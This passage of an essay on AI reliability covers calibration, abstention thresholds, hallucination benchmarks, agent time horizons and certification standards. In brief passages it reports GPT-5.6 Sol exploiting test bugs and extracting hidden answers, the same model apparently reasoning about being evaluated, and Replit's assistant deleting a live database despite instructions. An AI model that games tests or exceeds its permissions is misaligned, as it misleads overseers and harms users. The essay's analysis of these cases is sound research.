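Besides making a flat assertion or declining to answer, a system can give a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday, or attach a probability. "There is a 60% chance that the meeting is on Tuesday" doesn't become false if the meeting is on Wednesday.

Stating a probability also lets users apply their own thresholds. Under the scoring rule above, a claim at 60% confidence is worth acting on for someone who loses as much from a mistake as they gain from being right, but not for someone who loses nine times as much. A system that only answers or abstains has to use a threshold that may be wrong for the user.

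The probabilities need to be calibrated. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in a 1998 paper that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run for any sequence of events, even if the future does not resemble the past.

Imagine an opponent who controls the weather and wants to embarrass the forecaster. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can predict each forecast, send rain whenever it is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this trap by using chance, so that the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing the exact forecast. A simplified version works like this:

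1. The forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it has rained after each.
2. If the record for some value is accurate, or the forecaster hasn't used that value yet, it announces that value.
3. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring values, say 40% and 50%, with errors in opposite directions. It has rained on more than 40% of the "40%" days and on fewer than 50% of the "50%" days. Such a pair exists because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%.
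4. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, giving more or less weight to each according to the size of its error.

If it rains, the record for 40% gets worse or the record for 50% gets better, depending on which value the forecaster picked. A dry day does the opposite. With the right weights, these effects nearly cancel on average whatever the opponent does. Over time, the records therefore become accurate to within about the gap between neighbouring values, so a smaller gap makes them more accurate.

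A system can therefore be calibrated in the long run even in an open world, as long as someone reports what happened after each forecast. But calibrated forecasts can be useless, such as a forecast that gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages, so the forecasts can be badly off for some time after conditions change.

The difference between calibrated and informative forecasts matters when somebody has to decide which answers to use. Suppose two systems would each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 are right. Both are calibrated. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 75%, the first system always abstains and scores zero. The second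 gives only its 60 high-confidence answers and scores 54 − 3 × 6 = 36.

Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. They think withholding such answers may often be better, particularly from people who ignore warnings about low confidence.

### When doing nothing has a cost

The scoring rule so far treats abstaining as free. For an agent that must act, it often isn't. If abstaining costs c points, answering or acting pays when

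p > (L − c)/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 9 points for a mistake, the confidence needed to act is 90% if waiting has no penalty, 50% if the penalty for waiting is 4 points, and 10% if it is 8. A doctor can therefore be right to start antibiotics while far too unsure to state a diagnosis. When delay is as harmful as a mistake, the agent should always act on its best guess.

Abstaining often means handing the decision to a person, which takes that person's time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and abstains on 41% of them, as Qwen did at the highest reward in Jha and colleagues' experiment. If a person needs three minutes for each, the abstentions create more than 20 hours of work a day. The person must also know more than the agent does, or they will be guessing too.

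A system that says it doesn't know can't always get help in time. A radio signal between Earth and Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, so a rover whose wheels are slipping can't wait for advice. It can still gather information itself, as the "knows what it knows" learner does after each abstention. Pressing on a sheet of ice with a mechanical arm before driving onto it takes a few minutes, and may raise the rover's confidence enough to justify crossing.

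## Do more capable models make fewer false statements?

A model can make fewer false statements by knowing more or by guessing less. In OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini answered about the same number of questions correctly, but gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed less and gave 26 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 75 for o4-mini.

A stronger model may give fewer false answers only because its developers trained it to be more cautious, which they could also have done with a weaker model. To test whether reliability comes with capability, we therefore need to know how many questions a model gets right and how often it guesses on the rest.

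### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

Many of the current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, revised ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones.

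The test's best-known result is its "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

W / (W + P + A),

where W is the number of wrong answers, P the number of partly correct ones and A the number of abstentions. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. By the same formula, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA was 75/76, or 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's was 26/78, or 33%.

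GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

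The table converts the rates into results per 100 questions, because GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not the share of its answers that are false. The Gemini models' accuracies are published. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its net score of 48, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is assumed to be 68%, the same as that of Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1. The numbers are rounded.

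| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 68 (assumed) | 19 | 13 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The same 59% would mean about 30 wrong answers if GPT-6.2 Astra got 50 questions right, and about six if it got 90 right.

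A model's hallucination rate can rise even as it gives fewer false answers. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, was 50%. If it got 63% of the questions right, as it did on the older version of the test, it gave 18 or 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a rate of 59%, would give fewer wrong answers only if it got more than about 69% of the questions right.

The rate also depends on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model on the older version, but a month later its rate on the revised version was 4%. Faulty questions may explain part of the drop, because when a model rarely errs, mistakes in the answer key can account for many of its recorded errors. But removing such questions should also have lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate, which only fell from 51% to 50%. A gap of a few points between two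 models is therefore weak evidence that one is more honest about what it doesn't know.

### Capability, knowledge and willingness to guess

Artificial Analysis also combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In mid-November 2026, the scores were about 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. The three models are about equally capable by this measure, but their hallucination rates were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

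A score for not hallucinating makes up 5% of the index, so the index doesn't measure capability alone. If that score is 100 minus the hallucination rate, it gives Gemini 4 Carbon about two points over Claude Opus 5.5. That is more than Gemini's overall lead, so Claude Opus 5.5 may be slightly ahead on the other items despite its much higher hallucination rate.

Models from one company also show that how much a model knows and how readily it guesses can change separately. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% and that accuracy had risen by 4 points, to 63%. Wrong answers per 100 questions therefore fell from about 38 to 19. If GPT-6 Astra had guessed as readily as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have given about 34 wrong answers. So about 4 of the 19 fewer wrong answers came from knowing more,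 and about 15 came from guessing less.

Small models can be very cautious too. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B.

Still, models have improved on the test overall. When it came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. A year later, the leading models gave far more correct answers than wrong ones, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score in the table, at 54.

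Models with the same net score can behave very differently, however. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 46 on the revised test, which deducts one point for each wrong answer. Per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 68 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, while Gemini 4 Argon gave 48 and 2. For a user who would deduct three points for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 2 and Gemini 4 Argon 42. Claude Fable 5.1 is clearly better for a user who checks every answer anyway and only wants as many correct ones as possible.

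Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a model that abstains when uncertain may withhold answers that would have been right. On the older test, Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was 5 points below that of the earlier and much weaker Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon may have less knowledge of the test's topics, or it may abstain on questions that the earlier model guessed correctly. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but researchers could test this by also asking the model for its best guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

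Some of the strongest models are also better at reasoning than at recalling facts. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very difficult academic questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively.

### Errors in worlds where the truth is known

Models also make false statements about things they have just been shown, such as the contents of a file. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, studied these errors in small worlds where a program can work out the truth. They describe each world in three parts:

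- The *reference world* is the full state of affairs, its history and the rules by which it changes.
- The *view* is what the model can see of it.
- The *conflict policy* determines which source to believe when two disagree.

A model hallucinates if it makes a claim that is false in the reference world. For instance, if a signpost contradicts what the model can see, and the policy is to trust direct observation, then a model that repeats the signpost's claim is hallucinating. This definition is broader than confabulation because it also covers reasoning errors.

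Liu and colleagues built three kinds of world. The first has rooms on a grid, with objects, doors, fires and floods. The second uses chess positions, which a chess program can analyse. The third uses records of an agent's work on a Linux computer, and the model must answer questions about up to 60,000 characters of commands and output. The table shows error rates for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the grid world, and GPT-5.5, which did best overall in all three worlds.

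| What the question requires | Grid: GPT-4o-mini | Grid: GPT-5.5 | Linux: GPT-4o-mini | Linux: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is in view | 34.9% | 0.4% | 61.9% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier observations | 39.0% | 5.9% | 57.4% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes and effects | 30.9% | 25.3% | 39.6% | 0.9% |
| Recognising that the answer can't be known | 5.1% | 0.1% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| Combining several pieces of evidence | 28.7% | 2.7% | 46.2% | 1.9% |

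Models now rarely misread what is in view, but they make almost as many errors as before on questions about causes and effects in the grid world, such as which squares will still be passable after a flood has spread for several steps. On the Linux records, GPT-5.5 answered almost every question about causes correctly, but it confabulated in the strict sense by giving definite answers to nearly a quarter of the questions that the record couldn't settle.

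No kind of error in the table is common for GPT-5.5 in both worlds. In chess, its overall error rate was only 0.3%. These differences support Liu and colleagues' view that hallucinations have several distinct causes. They also make an average error rate a poor guide to any particular job, since a model that rarely overclaims about rooms on a grid may still overclaim about a computer's files.

More reasoning before answering sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6's errors about causes in the grid world rose from 20.1% to 25.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 19.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. But on the Linux records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved in every category, and its overall accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.2% at the highest reasoning setting. In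 chess, GPT-5.5 was wrong 48.3% of the time without reasoning. In most of these tests, however, models without reasoning could write only 256 tokens, while the others had about 16,000 for reasoning, so the comparison partly measures how much each model could write.

Models also relied too heavily on written text. In one fire level, Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.4% of questions wrong without a notice board and 42.0% wrong with an accurate one. Similarly, some models abandoned correct answers when Ahmed and colleagues showed them a document, but that document was outdated, whereas the notice board was accurate.

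### Doing the same job five times

Most of these tests measure how often a model is right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that reliability involves more than that, and take four dimensions of it from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency*: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
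- *Robustness*: it keeps working when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrive in a different format.
- *Predictability*: its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded.
- *Safety*: it rarely breaks the rules, and does little harm when it does.

They measure these with twelve quantities that are meant to be independent of accuracy. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they run each task several times, find its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 20. Its consistency is 1, and its user can learn which tasks to give it. Another agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. Its accuracy is the same, but its consistency is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and nobody can tell in advance when it will fail.

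Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. (The original τ-bench set had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors.) Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, gave its tools a 20% chance of failing, changed data formats and asked how confident it was in its result.

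Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. On τ-bench, reliability improved moderately, and on GAIA it hardly improved at all. Progress was also uneven:

- Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules.
- Consistency remained low, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.
- Recent models became better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.
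- Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when someone merely reworded the task.

The gains look so small partly because the overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three measures of robustness. The consistency formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. If a new model succeeds four times out of five on a task that its predecessor always failed, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though any user would prefer the new model. The study therefore leaves open whether agents fail less often than they used to, but it shows that their remaining failures are still hard to predict, at least in these two tests and with the one set of supporting software that each test used.

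Current evidence only partly supports the claim that models will become reliable as they become more capable. Greater capability removes many errors, including nearly all the simple reading errors in HalluWorld. It has done less to make agents behave consistently across repeated runs, and it doesn't determine whether a model guesses when it lacks a fact. Developers can sharply increase or reduce that tendency from one release to the next.

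### Beyond short answers

Tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of short questions that a model can answer or decline. A legal memo may contain dozens of claims, and a single invented one can ruin it. Artificial Analysis' version of a test by the legal software company Harvey therefore checks each document against its sources and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

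A document can also mislead by leaving something out. On one coding test, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor because it was more likely to omit key facts. A hallucination rate wouldn't count such omissions, since every sentence in the answer may be true.

A count of wrong answers also doesn't show how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common rule violation on τ-bench was getting a charge or refund wrong. They also cite a 2025 case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have an excellent average.

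## How reliable would a general intelligence have to be?

An agent that goes wrong once in 100 tasks may be good enough to sort email but far too unreliable to manage a live database. The reliability required therefore depends on what people want the system to do. If they only want it to know things, philosophers have long argued that knowledge does not require perfection.

### Knowledge without infallibility

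Most philosophers today are fallibilists, who hold that people can know something on grounds that don't guarantee its truth. A traveller who reads the departure board knows when her train leaves, even though departure boards are occasionally wrong. If knowledge required grounds that rule out every possibility of error, such as the evil demon René Descartes imagined deceiving us about everything we perceive, people would know almost nothing about the world.

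According to process reliabilism, the theory behind Alvin Goldman's definition of a reliable process, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A justified belief must at least be true to count as knowledge. *Chinese Chat Room* applies process reliabilism to language models partly because the theory requires only fairly reliable processes, not infallible ones.

If a departure board is wrong one morning, a traveller who repeats the time it shows is mistaken but isn't confabulating. A general intelligence could make this kind of mistake and still know most of what it tells people. But if it guessed a stranger's birthday, it wouldn't know the date even if the guess were right.

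Reliabilists don't agree on a minimum proportion of true beliefs, and even a high proportion may not be enough for knowledge. If you hold one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, your belief that it will lose is almost certainly true, yet many philosophers deny that you know it before the draw. This matters less to someone who only wants true answers than another difficulty with reliabilism does.

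### One answer, many success rates

Every answer results from many processes at once, and their success rates differ. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection in 1998 under the name of the generality problem. Suppose that a model correctly tells a nurse the maximum daily dose of a rare drug. With made-up figures, all of the following descriptions fit that answer:

| Process that produced the answer | Share of its answers that are true |
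|---|---|
| Answering any question | 96% |
| Answering a question about medicine | 93% |
| Answering a question about the dose of a rare drug | 70% |
| The same, with stated confidence above 90% | 88% |
| Answering this question on this occasion | 100% |

Whether the nurse has learned the dose from a reliable source depends on which row we use. The first row puts the dose in the same category as the capital of France. The last row contains a single case, so its success rate is 100% if the answer is true and 0% if it is false, which makes reliability the same as truth.

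The philosopher James Beebe proposed in 2004 using the broadest class that can't be divided in a way that changes the success rate. By that test, "a question about medicine" is too broad, because the model does much worse on rare drugs than on the rest of medicine. This is sensible advice for anyone testing an AI system, but someone has to find the divisions that matter. In an open world, a new kind of question can create a division that nobody has looked for.

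An error rate for a general system has the same ambiguity. GPT-5.5's error rate on Liu and colleagues' Linux records ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on the kind of question. Differences between fields can be even larger. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that agents could handle tasks of similar length in software and mathematics, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by sight. METR (2026) lists this among the limitations of its method.

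Engineers avoid ambiguity about reliability by stating the conditions a figure applies to. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) quotes the standard definition, which also requires a period of time. Someone can specify the conditions and period for a pump, but nobody can do so for a system meant to take on any task. A user can therefore learn very little from a single reliability figure or requirement for such a system.

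### How sure to be before acting

The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers, and the same reasoning applies to actions. Let W be the cost of acting when the action is wrong, and M the cost of doing nothing when the action would have been right. If the action is right with probability p, acting is better when its expected cost, (1 − p)W, is less than pM, the expected cost of doing nothing. This means

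p > W/(W + M).

Suppose an email assistant is deciding whether to archive a message that looks like a newsletter. If it archives an important message, the user loses two minutes finding it again. If it leaves a newsletter in the inbox, the user loses half a minute dealing with it. The assistant should archive the message if it is more than 2/2.5, or 80%, sure that it is a newsletter.

Suppose an agent finds a set of customer records that look like duplicates. Deleting them would save $100 in storage costs, but if they are the only copy, the company would lose $1 million. The agent should delete the records only if the probability that they are duplicates is above 1,000,000/1,000,100, or about 99.99%.

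If the agent can ask someone who knows, and asking costs $20 of that person's time, deleting the records without asking makes sense only if the expected loss is below $20, which means a chance of error below one in 50,000. Being able to ask so cheaply therefore raises the confidence the agent needs to act alone, but it also makes that confidence much less necessary, because an agent that is only 95% sure can ask and still get the right result.

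The threshold applies to each case, so a good average is not enough. An agent that is right 99.99% of the time overall may still be right only half the time about records with a particular kind of label, and it needs to recognise those cases. The formula also assumes that losses add up. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt a company, the company should demand more than 99.99%.

Some work requires high reliability because errors have serious consequences and the results are hard to check. METR estimates that certain tasks of this kind aren't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

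### Why long tasks are harder

To complete a long task as often as a short one, an agent must be much more reliable at each step. If it succeeds at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, and a single failure ruins the whole task, it completes a task of n steps with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Working backwards gives the error rate that a task allows. The table shows the highest acceptable rate per step.

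| Steps in the task | For 50% success | For 90% success | For 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 995 |
| 100 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,443 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 99,500 |

Errors compound when later work depends on earlier work, as in debugging a complicated program. A set of independent problems isn't a long task in this sense, however much time it takes in total. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A wrong answer to one problem doesn't affect the other 999.

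### A half-life for agents

Most real tasks don't consist of equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon isn't how long the agent can work on its own, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a very simple model of these results. Each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of work, as measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

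0.5^(t/T),

and the longest task it can complete with probability p has length

t = T × ln p / ln 0.5.

This gives task lengths of 0.32T for 80% success, 0.15T for 90% and about T/69 for 99%, where T is the length of task the agent completes half the time. If T is 12 hours, the agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by about ten.

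The model also predicts how long users must wait for reliability. For an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 50% to 99%, its 50% horizon has to double about six times. Ord estimated that this would take about four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a more recent doubling time of 129 days, which would shorten the wait to a little over two years.

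### What METR's figures show

Metavert also lists horizons for six AI models from METR's data file as of October 2026. The table compares their measured 80% horizons with those the constant-rate model predicts from their 50% horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
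| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 186 min | 0.18 |

All six models fall short of the prediction, by factors of 1.4 to 3.3. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure, had already reported such a gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

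Part of the shortfall may come from how METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The choice of tasks matters even more. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about five hours to 61.

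Stronger models are even harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers so often that its 50% horizon depended mostly on how the evaluators scored the cheating. METR (2026) obtained 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and it considers neither figure robust.

METR publishes no horizons for 99% success, so the figures at that level are little more than guesses. For Opus 4.6, the constant-rate model gives ten minutes, while extending METR's own type of curve through the two horizons in the table gives about 20 seconds.

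### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a Weibull curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall. In the best fits, the failure rate fell as the task went on for every AI model, and fell faster for people. If this is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and worse on short ones. The Weibull and METR's own curve fit METR's data about equally well, yet the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

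But a failure rate can also appear to fall because it is averaged over different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It will succeed on about 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that gives 75% success at one hour would give about 5% at ten. The average failure rate falls because the agent fails the hard tasks early, even though its failure rate is constant within every task.

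Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of METR's type can rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks. Zhao therefore also uses repeated runs of the same task, because how often they agree shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all runs at a certain length. Two runs of the same task should both succeed a quarter of the time if the tasks are equally hard, but half the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

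After allowing for such differences, Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the rate seemed to rise. That result depends on assumptions the data can't test, including that a long task resembles a short one continued for longer. In the newer data set, it also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

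Success rates vary widely between tasks. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is the generality problem again, because the overall success rate of about 50% is accurate for few of the individual tasks.

Agents may also fail more often at longer tasks because those tasks are more difficult, rather than because they have more steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each task as an opponent whose strength is its length. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon T succeeds at a task of length t with probability T/(T + t), which gives 80% success at T/4 and 99% at T/99. This account fits the data about as well as the constant rate does. If it is correct, making fewer slips on easy steps would not help agents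 much with long tasks.

Experiments that control task length favour the simple chain more clearly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and compared how well several curves described the decline in success for 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, the best fit was a curve on which each extra unit of length multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction. In the other eight, strong models stayed near-perfect up to some critical length and then failed abruptly, so excellent results on shorter tasks would not have predicted the failure.

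### Errors that get repaired

The calculation for chains assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail, but agents can notice errors and correct them. If an agent makes errors at rate e per step and corrects a share r of them before they do damage, its effective error rate is e(1 − r). The table shows the effect for an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong.

| Share of errors repaired | Effective error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
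|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

People rely heavily on correcting their mistakes. METR cites research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. At one error in 200 steps, someone who never corrected a mistake would complete 1,000 steps correctly less than 1% of the time. Accountants and surgeons can finish long pieces of work because they catch most of their mistakes. A general intelligence that was equally good at catching its own wouldn't need an error rate as low as one in 9,500 steps.

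Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The newer agents still struggled in "messier" environments that gave no clear feedback. An agent can see that something is wrong when a program crashes, but it gets no such signal when it puts a false figure in a report.

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, recommend checkpoints at which an agent reviews its work and retries any step that looks inconsistent. If a check catches every error and the second attempt is independent of the first, a 1% failure rate per step falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the agent completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time. But second attempts often aren't independent. Suppose one step in 1,000 is of a kind the agent always gets wrong, and its overall failure rate is still 1%. With the same perfect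 check and one retry, the agent completes 1,000 steps only about 34% of the time.

Checks also use computing power and can raise false alarms. A retry can't undo an irreversible step such as a money transfer, so the stricter calculation, which assumes errors can't be repaired, applies to those steps.

### How many tests would show it?

Suppose a company claims that its system makes fewer than one error in 10,000 answers. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

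n ≈ 3/e.

If a system makes no errors in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show this for a rate of one in 10,000, we need about 30,000 trials without an error. If the system makes a single error, we need about 47,000 trials in total.

A system that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test. If its true error rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. Even a system with a tenth of that error rate has only a 74% chance.

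METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 tasks in each range of task lengths, which agrees with the rule of three. The answer key must also have a lower error rate than the system being tested. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no honest system can score above 98%, and every model will appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

Running 100 tasks 300 times each produces 30,000 results, but if nearly all the repeats agree, they provide little more evidence about new tasks than 100 results would. According to Zhao, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that 83% of the groups of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

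### Representative of what?

The rule of three also requires the trials to be drawn at random from the cases the system will meet in use. In an open world, nobody can draw that sample, because some of those cases don't exist yet.

A small change in the questions a system receives can invalidate the limit that testing placed on its error rate. Suppose a system completes 30,000 trials without an error, and later 1% of its questions are of a new kind, which it gets wrong 30% of the time. Its overall error rate is now at least 0.3%, which is 30 times the 0.01% limit that the trials seemed to establish. More trials with the old kind of question would not have revealed the problem.

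Even if a system faces no new kinds of question, the guarantee covers only its average error rate. If 30 of the 30,000 test questions were about drug doses, the results show only that the error rate on doses is probably below about 10%. A hospital that wants an error rate below one in 10,000 on doses needs 30,000 questions about doses, and testing a system with a thousand such uses to the same standard would take 30 million questions.

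A capable system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, so its behaviour there may not be representative of its behaviour elsewhere. Test results also describe only the version tested, so the count of error-free trials has to restart after each update unless somebody can show that the update changed nothing relevant.

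### What aviation and medicine require

Aviation regulators set some of the strictest standards in engineering. In the United States and Europe, they require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

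Manufacturers therefore supplement testing by measuring how often components fail and calculating how likely several are to fail together. This doesn't work for software, which fails because of design mistakes instead of wear. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish such low failure rates for software. Regulators instead examine how developers specified, wrote and checked each part of the program. That approach requires a precise specification, which nobody has for "answer any question correctly".

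Drug regulators accept much weaker evidence before approval and keep collecting evidence afterwards. An international guideline on drugs for long-term use suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken a new drug before approval. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, its rate is probably below one in 500. Rarer effects will appear only once many more people take the drug, so regulators require companies to report them and can withdraw approval.

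IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, had to meet an even lower standard. In 2018 it became the first AI system that US regulators approved to make a diagnosis without a doctor. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported that it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease, above the required 85%, so it missed about one in eight. That may be acceptable because many people with diabetes otherwise go without an eye examination, which is itself a serious risk. The approval also stated the conditions of use, including which patients the system could examine and which camera it needed.

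A general system could be approved in the same way, for one stated use at a time, with people counting its errors after each release. Its record with eye photographs would count for very little toward approval to calculate drug doses.

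## Which capabilities and architectures could make its answers reliable?

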